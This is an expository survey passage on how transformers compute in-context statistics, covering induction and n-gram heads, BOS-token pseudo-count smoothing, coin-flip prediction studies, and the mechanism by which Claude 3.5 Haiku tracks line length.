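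- A random chain returns to the same state after two steps slightly more often than chance would suggest, on average 10.8% of the time with 10 states instead of 10%. This makes the previous position a slightly better guide than other positions and increases δ at a rate proportional to 1/N.
- If one state often follows another, the running average at the second state contains slightly more of the first. This increases β at a rate proportional to (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N)/N, or roughly (log N)/N.

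When both numbers are large enough, the softmax strengthens their combined effect and the loss drops suddenly. Both rates approach zero as N grows, which agrees with Varre and colleagues' theorem. If the model is trained only on the last prediction in each sequence, the analysis predicts a plateau duration proportional to N/log N. Experiments confirmed this for the simplified model and for a more standard two-layer transformer without MLP1. Resampling the second-to-last state, which removes the first bias, slowed the early growth of δ as predicted. More complex optimisers and positional encodings add effects that the theory doesn't capture.

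The same timing determines whether a model with few chains ever develops an induction head. Memorisation takes longer with more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time however many there are. Whichever develops first improves the predictions and leaves the other with a weaker training signal. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold of 94 chains, and giving MLP2 the identity of the chain that produced the sequence raised the threshold about tenfold.

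### Recognising a chain from an average

In unigram recognition, the average gives the frequency of each state in the context. These frequencies indicate which known chain is the likely source, because each chain spends a characteristic share of its time in each state. MLP1 and MLP2 then combine these frequencies with the current state to produce the stored probabilities.

Unigram frequencies distinguish chains poorly when there are many of them, so the model later turns to pairs. The first attention layer and MLP1 encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

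φ = (1/n) × (λ(s₀, s₁) + λ(s₁, s₂) + ... + λ(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)).

MLP2 uses φ, called a task vector, and the current state to predict the next state. The MLP in the first layer is essential. If λ were just a weighted sum of the two states' vectors, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, because almost every occurrence of a state is the first member of one pair and the second member of another.

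To test this account, Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector for a sequence from one chain with the task vector for another chain. The model then predicted according to the second chain's probabilities, although its input was still the first chain's sequence.

Uniform averaging over pairs can also replace the induction head. With 10 states, there are 100 possible pairs, so a task vector of about 100 dimensions can hold all the transition frequencies. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to be uniform in a model of about this width, the model trained on many chains still learned bigram estimation for new chains. An induction head needs far fewer dimensions because it collects only the frequencies that matter for the current state. The lookup task involved the same trade-off, since uniform attention had to retain every stored value at once.

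### Matching longer contexts

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues used a harder task in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024). Each context contains 10 to 20 strings produced by the same random machine with at most 12 main states, and the model has to continue in the same language. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they gave each position information about the last two tokens. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the same two tokens. Akyürek and colleagues call such heads n-gram heads.

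Probes on the hidden vectors support the view that transformers store proportions. The probes recovered bigram and trigram frequencies more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts.

The predictions also resembled those of n-gram models. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 means they are identical. A 12-layer transformer's predictions had an average distance of 0.36 from the true probabilities and 0.21 from a trigram model's predictions. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small MLP that received only the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies and learned to combine them. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a bigram model.

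Adding fixed n-gram heads to models with 340 million parameters also lowered their perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. Such frequencies are therefore useful for predicting natural language, and the improvement suggests that models of this size do not fully compute them on their own.

### Context frequencies in pretrained language models

There is good evidence that pretrained models' predictions depend on frequencies in the context. The evidence that they obtain these frequencies by uniform averaging is much weaker. In most cases, an induction head could produce the same behaviour.

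When *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated a short sentence in the input, the model's probabilities for the repeated tokens rose quickly and then levelled off near certainty. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier findings of the same effect, as well as neurons whose activity increases with each repetition. Bigram frequencies alone can't explain the rise, because if each word occurs only once in the sentence, its successor already has a frequency of 100% after the first copy, and further copies don't change that. The number of repetitions or the length of the matching text must also affect the prediction.

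Repetition may also reflect the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this explanation with one based on copying circuits, but it also cites Aoyama and Wilcox, who connect the two: how often bigrams repeat in the training text determines whether induction heads form.

Studies of individual heads have found parts of the necessary circuits. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B that pass information about preceding tokens forward. When one of these heads was removed, a later induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it could hardly select those from the right context. The paper suggests that these heads may help build up n-gram statistics, but it does not test this directly.

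*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from novels. Excluding attention sinks, 1.5% of attention went to earlier occurrences of the current token and 1.7% to the token after its last occurrence, while 45% went to the preceding 64 tokens. The small shares do not rule out specialised heads, since 1.5% equals the combined attention of about 15 average heads.

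Coin flips provide a cleaner test because the correct probabilities are known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads coming next. Without any flips, every model favoured heads. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's actual bias, though a gap remained after 100.

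An induction head could also produce this result without averaging over the whole context. In a prompt of the form "it landed on heads, then on tails, then on tails", every outcome follows the word "on", so an induction head that averages what came after "on" would output exactly the proportion of flips that landed on heads.

The models also do not weight all flips equally. Gupta and colleagues described the predictions by a running count in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor γ, with γ = 1 for a uniform average. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.33 for OLMoE, so the total weight of all flips cannot exceed that of about 8 new flips for Llama and 1.5 for OLMoE. However, the coin's bias changed halfway through these sequences, so giving more weight to recent flips was sensible. The total attention to a group of flips was almost unrelated to the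 accuracy of the prediction, although such totals can hide the effect of a few important heads.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested newer models and separated the proportion of heads from the amount of evidence behind it. They measured how much the predicted probability of heads changed with the proportion of heads in a list of 64 flips, where a slope of 1 means that the prediction follows the proportion exactly. The slope was 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for Qwen3-8B. When the prompt stated the coin's bias instead of listing flips, Llama's slope was only 0.01, so its next-token predictions depended on the flips. Li and colleagues did not find this pattern in some other models.

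Models could also estimate the proportion without counting accurately. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 flips, Qwen3-32B gave estimates that rose with the proportion of heads in the list (slope 0.59), but it counted the heads correctly in only 5% of cases.

Li and colleagues added 16 new flips to measure how much weight the models gave the original 64. In a uniform average, the original flips would count four times as much as the new ones. When the new flips were on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B gave all 64 original flips only as much weight as 17 new ones. When the new flips continued the original line, its predictions did not respond to them, whereas a uniform average over all 80 flips would have a slope of 0.2 against the share of heads among the new flips. Qwen3.8-27B came close, with a slope of 0.18, but three quarters of its layers use a recurrent state instead of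 attention over earlier positions.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues hid the first 48 of the 64 flips from all later positions in Llama-3.1-8B. This removed about two thirds of the list's influence on the prediction, even though the model had processed the remaining flips with the hidden ones in view. The later flips therefore don't seem to carry a full summary of the earlier ones, and the model appears to read the individual flips again when predicting. An averaging head would work this way, but they did not identify the heads responsible.

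## The beginning-of-sequence token as a source of pseudo-counts

An induction head that averages the tokens after earlier occurrences of the current context gives the same prediction after four occurrences as after four hundred, if the proportions of those tokens are the same. Four observations are much weaker evidence, so a good predictor should rely on them less. To do that, it needs the number of observations, which an average alone doesn't contain. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that the BOS token can make the prediction depend on this number without any later layer computing it.

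### Why raw frequencies fail for rare contexts

Suppose there are three possible tokens, "a", "b" and "c", and the current context has occurred four times, followed by "a", "a", "a" and "b". Raw counting gives probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The zero is the most serious problem, because the training loss would be infinite if "c" came next even once. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that comes next.

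Longer contexts make such gaps more common. With a vocabulary of five tokens, there are 25 possible contexts of two tokens but 3,125 of five, and a text of 1,000 tokens leaves out at least two thirds of the five-token contexts. Older language models, which counted word sequences in large collections of text, had the same problem. Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. If this pair is missing from the training text, raw counting gives it a probability of zero, even though it is good English.

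The simplest remedy is add-α smoothing, which adds a constant pseudo-count α to every count:

probability of m = (count of m + α) / (n + α|V|).

Here n is the number of times the context has occurred and |V| is the number of possible tokens. With α = 1, the example gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

This formula also has a Bayesian justification. Assume that the next-token probabilities after each context come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with all its parameters equal to α. With α = 1, every list is equally likely. A larger α favours lists with similar probabilities, and a smaller one favours lists dominated by a few tokens. Updating the distribution on the tokens seen after the context adds their counts to its parameters, and the mean of the updated distribution is the add-α formula. If the assumption is true, no other prediction has a lower expected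 loss.

Edelman and colleagues derived this estimate, with α = 1, for their Markov chains, but their two-layer construction outputs raw frequencies. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) found that trained two-layer transformers come close to the smoothed estimate on such chains, and that a single layer of Mamba, a recurrent architecture, comes closer. The paper's construction for a simplified Mamba adds up transition counts in its state, so it can include pseudo-counts by adding a constant vector. A softmax head divides by the total when it averages, so a constant added afterwards would have the same influence however often the context had occurred. A transformer therefore has to add the pseudo-counts before or during the division.

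### The two-layer construction

D'Angelo and colleagues work with a simplified "disentangled" transformer. It has no MLPs, and it appends each head's output to the residual stream as new coordinates instead of adding it to the existing ones. Their construction extends the two-layer bigram calculation to contexts of k tokens:

1. The first layer has k copying heads instead of one, so each position holds its own token and the k tokens before it.
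2. The second layer has one head, which compares the current context with the k tokens before each earlier position. Agreement at the i-th place adds βᵢ to that position's score.
3. The BOS token gets a score of κ. Its vector has the value 1/|V| in every coordinate, so it is the uniform distribution over tokens. It resembles every token equally, and its score therefore doesn't depend on the current context.
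4. The head averages the tokens at all these positions, and the output layer uses the average directly as the prediction.

Let M be the set of places where an earlier context agrees with the current one, and let β_M be the sum of the βᵢ for those places. N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly this pattern of agreement, and N_M(m) is the number of those that hold token m. The predicted probability of m is then

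(e^κ / |V| + Σ e^(β_M) N_M(m)) / (e^κ + Σ e^(β_M) N_M),

where both sums run over all possible sets M, including the empty one.

In the construction, the BOS score depends partly on the distance from the last position to the first, so one set of weights works only for a single input length and only for the prediction after the last token. In their experiments, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained their models on that prediction alone.

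### How the BOS score sets the pseudo-count

Let b = β₁ + ... + β_k be the score of an exact match, and suppose that the βᵢ are so large that partial matches get negligible weight. If the context has occurred n times, the BOS weight is

e^κ / (e^κ + n e^b) = e^(κ−b) / (e^(κ−b) + n).

When κ = b, this is 1/(n + 1), the BOS weight used for counting. In general, the BOS token has the same influence as e^(κ−b) matches, spread evenly over the |V| tokens. Each token therefore gets a pseudo-count of α = e^(κ−b) / |V|, so a particular α requires κ = b + ln(α|V|).

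In the example with three tokens, α = 1 requires e^(κ−b) = 3. The BOS weight is then 3/7, and each of the four matches gets 1/7. The BOS weight is split equally among "a", "b" and "c", which adds 1/7 to each. With the matches included, the totals are 4/7 for "a", 2/7 for "b" and 1/7 for "c", as in the add-one formula.

The table keeps the proportions of three a's to one b and changes only how often the context has occurred.

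| Occurrences n | BOS weight | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 0.721 | 0.256 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 0.007 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.002 |

The prediction moves from the uniform distribution to the raw frequencies as evidence accumulates, because softmax makes the BOS token compete with the matches.

Giving BOS the same score as a match, as in the counting construction, adds only one pseudo-count in total. The prediction after four occurrences would then be 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. Setting α = 1 gives BOS far too much weight when the vocabulary is large. With 100,000 tokens, BOS would count as much as 100,000 matches and would still get 99% of the attention after 1,000 occurrences.

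### What partial matches add

Add-α smoothing gives every unseen continuation of a context the same probability. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, "the" and "thou" are equally probable after "burnish", although "the" is much more common overall. In Chen and Goodman's comparison on newspaper text and other English prose, additive smoothing performed poorly, and methods that also used shorter contexts did better.

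One of these methods is Jelinek–Mercer interpolation, which mixes the frequencies for contexts of different lengths. For a context of one token, it predicts

λ × (bigram frequency) + (1 − λ) × (unigram frequency),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. An attention head does something similar if its scores are not too large. Suppose a match has weight e^β and every other position has weight 1. This is the same as giving every position a weight of 1, which yields the unigram frequencies, and each match an extra weight of γ = e^β − 1, which yields the bigram frequencies. With n matches among N positions, and no BOS token, the head's output is the mixture above with

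λ = γn / (γn + N).

For e^β = 10 and 44 positions, λ is 0 with no matches, 0.45 with 4 and 0.80 with 20. A standard Jelinek–Mercer model sets its λ in advance or tunes it on separate data, but the head's λ varies with the sequence. If the context has not occurred before, the head uses the unigram frequencies alone. Katz back-off, another classical method, has an explicit rule for switching to a shorter context in this case.

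With longer contexts, the head can also use earlier contexts that only partly match the current one. The next table extends the example to two-token contexts, again without BOS, and shows each position's weight relative to an exact match. Each matching token multiplies a position's weight by 10.

| Agreement | Positions | Weight of each | Tokens there (a, b, c) | Contribution (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
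| Both tokens | 4 | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| One token | 20 | 0.1 | 4, 6, 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 1 |
| Neither token | 20 | 0.01 | 5, 5, 10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 3.45, 1.65 and 1.1, which gives probabilities of about 0.56, 0.27 and 0.18. The partial matches act as pseudo-counts that favour "c", because "c" often followed similar contexts. In a counting head, the same contributions would be phantom matches that make the count wrong.

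The classical methods of Jelinek–Mercer and Katz shorten a context by dropping its oldest token, so they never use a context that matches only on the older token. The head uses these contexts as well as those that match only on the newer token, and separate values of β₁ and β₂ can give the two kinds different weights.

Smoothing through partial matches depends on input length, because longer inputs contain more partial matches. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate value of β at which these matches add the desired α on average. For two-token contexts, a vocabulary of five tokens and α = 1, β is about 2.0 for a 64-token input and 4.4 for a 1,024-token input. A BOS pseudo-count stays the same at every length, as long as the scores are high enough to suppress the partial matches.

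### What the trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on sequences of five possible tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. If all 25 contexts were equally common, the current one would have occurred about once in a 32-token sequence, two or three times in 64 tokens and about 40 times in 1,024. They used two kinds of random source:

- With an independent prior, the probabilities after each context come from a separate Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. One context gives no information about another, and add-one smoothing is the best possible prediction.
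- With a hierarchical prior, contexts that end in the same token have similar probabilities. Each two-token context has probabilities drawn around those for its most recent token, which are in turn drawn around a common base. The best prediction has no simple formula, but if the probabilities for the shorter context were known, it would add five pseudo-counts distributed in the same proportions.

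They compared the hand-built construction with trained disentangled transformers. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer with 64 dimensions, learned embeddings, layer normalisation and an MLP. Training took a million steps. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prior | BOS token | Where the trained second layer attends | Predictions |
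|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Exact and partial matches | Approach the best possible |
| Independent | Yes | Exact matches and BOS | Close to the best possible |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Exact and partial matches | Better than every add-α baseline |

On the independent prior without BOS, the hand-built model with β = 100 reproduced raw counting and had a high error on short sequences. Lowering β according to the formula brought it close to add-one smoothing, and the trained models behaved similarly. With BOS, even the β = 100 model's predictions were close to the best possible, and the trained models stopped using partial matches, which carry no information under this prior.

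The models trained on the hierarchical prior still used partial matches even though a BOS token was available. With only β₁ and β₂ trained, the construction performed as well as the fully trained models. In the trained disentangled models, β₁ was larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent token got more weight than a match on the older one. That fits the prior, in which contexts that share their most recent token have similar probabilities.

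The standard transformer recovered the predicted attention patterns on the hierarchical task, at both 32 and 128 tokens. Its two first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two places back. The second layer attended most to exact matches and gave some weight to partial ones. Disentangled models on the independent task showed the clearest pattern for BOS pseudo-counts, attending only to exact matches and BOS.

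D'Angelo and colleagues made the predicted solution easier to find. They fixed the BOS vector at the uniform distribution in the trained models, so training had to find only its score. In the disentangled model without BOS whose weights they display, the first layer started with the copying heads already in place. They also used only α = 1 for the independent prior, so their results don't show whether the BOS score would shift by ln α for other priors, as the formula predicts.

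Feder and Urbanke (2026) note in *Learning Source Structure* that the comparison used count-based baselines instead of the exact Bayesian prediction. The results on the hierarchical prior therefore don't show how close the models came to the best possible prediction. Feder and Urbanke computed that prediction for other sources, including 64-state chains whose transition probabilities all derive from one hidden base distribution. When a token appears for the first time, uniform pseudo-counts alone would give a uniform prediction for the next token. In this situation, their eight-layer transformers used what had followed other tokens and came within 0.015 bits of the exact Bayesian prediction. Models trained on chains with a known, uniform base predicted almost uniformly in the same situation, which is correct for those chains.

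Smoothing can also happen after attention. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention collects the counts and the MLP learns how to turn them into a prediction. Some of the rules their models learned go beyond pseudo-counts. In one experiment, every training sequence came from a coin that gave ones either 20% or 80% of the time. Each one multiplies the odds of the 80% coin by four, and each zero divides them by four, so the best prediction depends on the difference between the two counts. After 501 ones and 500 zeros, the best predicted probability of another one is 0.68, whereas add-one smoothing gives about 0.50. On such coins, a two-layer transformer trained on these two biases had a total loss over 256 predictions that was 2.293 bits lower than that of one trained on all biases equally, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding ideal predictors.

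### Reading the BOS weight or mixing it in

A counting head keeps the BOS weight in a separate coordinate as a signal for the MLP. In a smoothing head, the BOS token writes to the same coordinates as the ordinary tokens, so its contribution becomes part of the prediction without any layer having to compute n.

Smoothing therefore needs much less precision than counting. With three pseudo-counts in total, going from 99 to 100 matches lowers the BOS weight from 0.0294 to 0.0291. A model has to distinguish these two weights to count the matches, but if the raw frequencies stay the same, the change shifts each smoothed probability by at most 0.0002.

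We can distinguish a counting head from a smoothing head by the BOS token's value vector and how later layers use it, but not by the drop in BOS weight as matches accumulate, which occurs in both.

The first token may not supply pseudo-counts in large language models. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), its value vector in ordinary pretrained attention is close to zero, so attention to it mainly scales down the head's output. With the weights from the three-token example, such a head would output 3/7, 1/7 and 0 instead of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. When there are few matches, the weaker output would leave more of the prediction to the rest of the network. This could also act as smoothing, but it would not add uniform pseudo-counts. D'Angelo and colleagues leave large models and natural text to future work.

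## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict where each line will end. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in the current line. The attention heads that compute this count use the previous newline, the symbol that ends a line, as a reference token. But these heads don't attend uniformly, and they don't get the count by inverting an attention weight.

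### Why the task requires a count

In one of the test prompts, the longest earlier line has 49 characters, which suggests a limit of about 50. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number in the prompt is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters, and Haiku predicts the word.

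A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens. Tokens differ in length, so to find the number of characters in the current line, the model has to combine the lengths of all the tokens since the last newline. It also has to infer the width limit from earlier lines, calculate how many characters remain, and compare that number with the length of the next word.

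Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

### A curved path instead of a single number

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (counting from 0) predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A linear probe can read a count stored as a single number or in a more complicated code, so this result doesn't show which one the model uses.

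To find the code, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisted curve, and the count determines the position along it. The curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

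Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed the model's internal vectors into features, directions that are each active on only a few inputs. Ten features cover the curve. For example, one is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strength indicates where the count lies between them. The ranges get wider for larger counts. Feature dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

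The count is approximate. Probes trained to pick the right count out of 150 had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

A curve separates neighbouring counts better than a straight line of the same overall size. If neighbours must be a distance δ apart, a line from the origin needs a vector of length 150δ for the count of 150. A circle can hold 150 points with the same spacing at a radius of about 24δ, and all its vectors have the same length. A curve also helps because layer normalisation would erase a count stored only in a vector's length. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more and separate neighbours further.

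With 150 dimensions, every count could have its own direction, but this would use up much of the residual stream. Fitting the curve into six dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. They reproduced this pattern in a simple simulation in which points on a sphere attract their neighbours and repel all other points.

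### How the early heads build the count

The calculation starts with the token embeddings, which contain each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues analysed the embeddings by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, and found that the lengths formed a rough circle. Attention then has to combine the tokens' lengths into a total.

As a simplified model, Gurnee and colleagues describe a single head that starts with all its attention on the newline. Each later token takes a fixed share α, so after j tokens the newline keeps 1 − αj. The newline's value is 0, and each token's value is its length ℓ. The head therefore outputs

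α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓⱼ),

which is proportional to the number of characters in the line. With uniform attention, the newline and the j tokens would each get 1/(j + 1), and the output would be close to the average token length.

The table compares the two for the example line with α = 0.05. For simplicity, it treats each word, with its space and punctuation, as one token.

| Last word so far | Characters | Newline weight, uniform | Output, uniform | Newline weight, fixed shares | Output, fixed shares |
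|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number | 26 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| called | 42 | 0.125 | 5.25 | 0.65 | 2.1 |

The uniform average hardly changes between the two words. A later layer could still recover the counts by dividing the average by the newline's weight, since 5.2/0.2 = 26 and 5.25/0.125 = 42. With fixed shares, the output grows in proportion to the count, so no division is needed.

However, each token can take a fixed share α of the attention only if the newline's score falls as the line gets longer. If each token adds 1 to the softmax denominator, the newline must add 1/α − j after j tokens. With α = 0.05, that is 16 after four tokens and 13 after seven. In the counting construction, by contrast, the BOS token's score is constant. A constant but very high newline score gives nearly the same result on short lines, as in Shaffy and colleagues' regression models. The head also stops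 working after 1/α tokens, here 20, because the newline's attention has then fallen to zero.

Haiku's heads follow a rougher version of this scheme. Gurnee and colleagues identified five important heads in layer 0. Each attends almost entirely to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually shifts its attention to a limited number of recent tokens. Each head shifts at a different distance from the newline.

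They describe one of these heads, L0H1, in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. Its output supports some counts and suppresses others:

| Where L0H1 attends | Effect on the estimated count |
|---|---|
| Newline only | Supports 5 to 20, suppresses 30 to 80 |
| Recent tokens of average length | Supports about 40 |
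| Recent tokens shorter than 4 characters | Supports 10 to 35, suppresses counts above 40 |
| Recent tokens of 5 or more characters | Suppresses 10 to 35, supports counts above 40 |
| Newline and recent tokens | Mixes these effects in proportion to attention |

These effects make sense as rough estimates of the line's length. If the newline still gets all the attention, the line has only a few tokens, or about 15 characters. If it gets none, the line has at least about eight tokens, or about 40 characters at five characters per token. The heads then adjust this estimate using the lengths of the recent tokens. Most of the important heads also attend more to longer tokens.

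After the shift, L0H1 cannot distinguish a line of 10 tokens from one of 20 if the recent tokens have the same lengths, but a head that shifts later can. Each layer 0 head's output moves almost along a straight line, but the outputs of different heads move at different points in the line of text, so their sum follows a curve.

The count estimated from the five layer 0 heads had an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate by repeating the process with both the token lengths and the estimate from layer 0. With 11 heads from the two layers, R² rose to 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention heads affected the count representation four times as much as the MLPs did.

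### How the newline differs from a BOS token in counting

Like the BOS token, the newline is a fixed reference that loses attention as more tokens follow. But the rest of the calculation is different:

| | Counting with BOS | Counting characters in Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Reference token | One BOS token for the whole input | The latest newline, with a new one for each line |
| Weight on the reference | Falls as 1/(n + 1) | Stays near 1, then drops towards 0 |
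| Weight on other tokens | Equal for all matches | Concentrated on recent tokens, often favouring long ones |
| Getting the count | An MLP inverts the weight | Several heads add up rough estimates |

In Haiku, the newline's value contributes an estimate that the line is still short, whereas in the simplified model its value is zero. The BOS token in D'Angelo and colleagues' smoothing heads similarly contributes a default prediction, which later evidence outweighs. Haiku's heads compute weighted averages, as all softmax heads do, but they don't use uniform attention to recover n from 1/(n + 1).

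### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline, Haiku stores the length of the line that just ended, again on a curve. It seems to compute this length similarly, but with a partly different set of heads, probably because the current token is itself a newline. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit. It might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

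To detect the end of a line, certain heads compare the current count i with the line width k. A circle shows why a curved code helps. Let the query contain the count as (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the key contain the width as (cos ωk, sin ωk), where ω sets how far one character moves the point around the circle. Their dot product is cos(ω(k − i)), which is largest when the two are equal. If the head first rotates the count forward by ε characters, the dot product becomes

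cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

and its peak moves to k − i = ε. The head then attends most strongly to the earlier newline when ε characters remain, whatever the line width.

If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, their product would grow with both. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for distances adds a constant coordinate, so its dot product gives a difference. That difference rises or falls steadily, so it has no peak at a chosen distance.

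Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the same kind of rotation appears in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for counts with those for line widths. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity was highest for equal values but never exceeded about 0.25. After the query and key matrices of one of these heads, called boundary heads, transformed the directions, the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

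A single boundary head isn't enough to track how many characters remain in the line, because its output is similar when 5 and when 17 remain. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different offsets, typically about three in a layer. Each is sensitive to different distances, and their summed output follows a two-dimensional curve that separates distances across the whole relevant range.

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, 8 characters remain, and counting the space before each word, "aluminum" needs 9 and "tin" needs 4.

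Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and tested it on real text. Its AUC for distinguishing positions with and without a newline was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors arise because Haiku does not always predict the right next word.

### Changing the count and misleading the model

Probes show that information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from an early layer. The prediction loss increased greatly when the next token was a newline but changed little otherwise. As a baseline, they removed random subspaces of the same size.

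The researchers also changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a newline. The same kind of replacement worked in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining. These experiments show that the model uses both quantities, but they do not test how individual heads compute them.

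Gurnee and colleagues tested the counting heads with a misleading input. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, "@@" marks the start of a section, and some of these heads attend to it instead of the previous newline. They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. The heads attended to it there as well, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

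They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most reduced the newline's probability only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly ones common in code such as ">>" and "}}", strongly disrupted the prediction. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect.

That correlation could also arise because code symbols make the model expect a different kind of text. A further test supports the explanation that "@@" changes the model's count. When the prompt explicitly asked for a comparison of two lengths, "@@" could also change the answer. If the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative as the shorter one, as expected if it counted from "@@".

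### Evidence from other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in publicly available models. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and measured how often the models predicted a newline in the right place. It also trained linear probes to read the character count at each layer.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
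|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 |

The largest GPT-2 model did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. The stronger models also had curved count representations, which lay mostly within three dimensions instead of Haiku's six. In all seven models examined with probes, the count was easiest to read in a layer after the first two.

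With the width fixed at 150, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so these probes can't show which of the two a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curve affects behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the average count vectors in layer 5 follow a helix-like path, with 96.8% of their variation in three directions. Removing these directions increased the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

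They then trained small additions to the model's weights with different training targets and measured the average error on lines of up to 300 characters.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens, including newlines | 4.6 |
| An ideal helix in layer 5 | 7.3 |
| The correct count on a single linear probe | 7.9 |

The helix was only slightly better than a single number as a training target, so most of its benefit seems to come from teaching the model the count rather than from the helical shape. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so training must have changed other parts of the representation that matter for the prediction. Neither Todd's group nor T-Tech traced the heads that build the count, so it is unclear whether these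 models also use the newline as a reference.

Learned features can also capture structure that is not relevant to a model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found this in transcoders, which approximate an MLP with learned features. Gurnee and colleagues used a different kind of feature dictionary, and they changed Haiku's count using average vectors instead of features.

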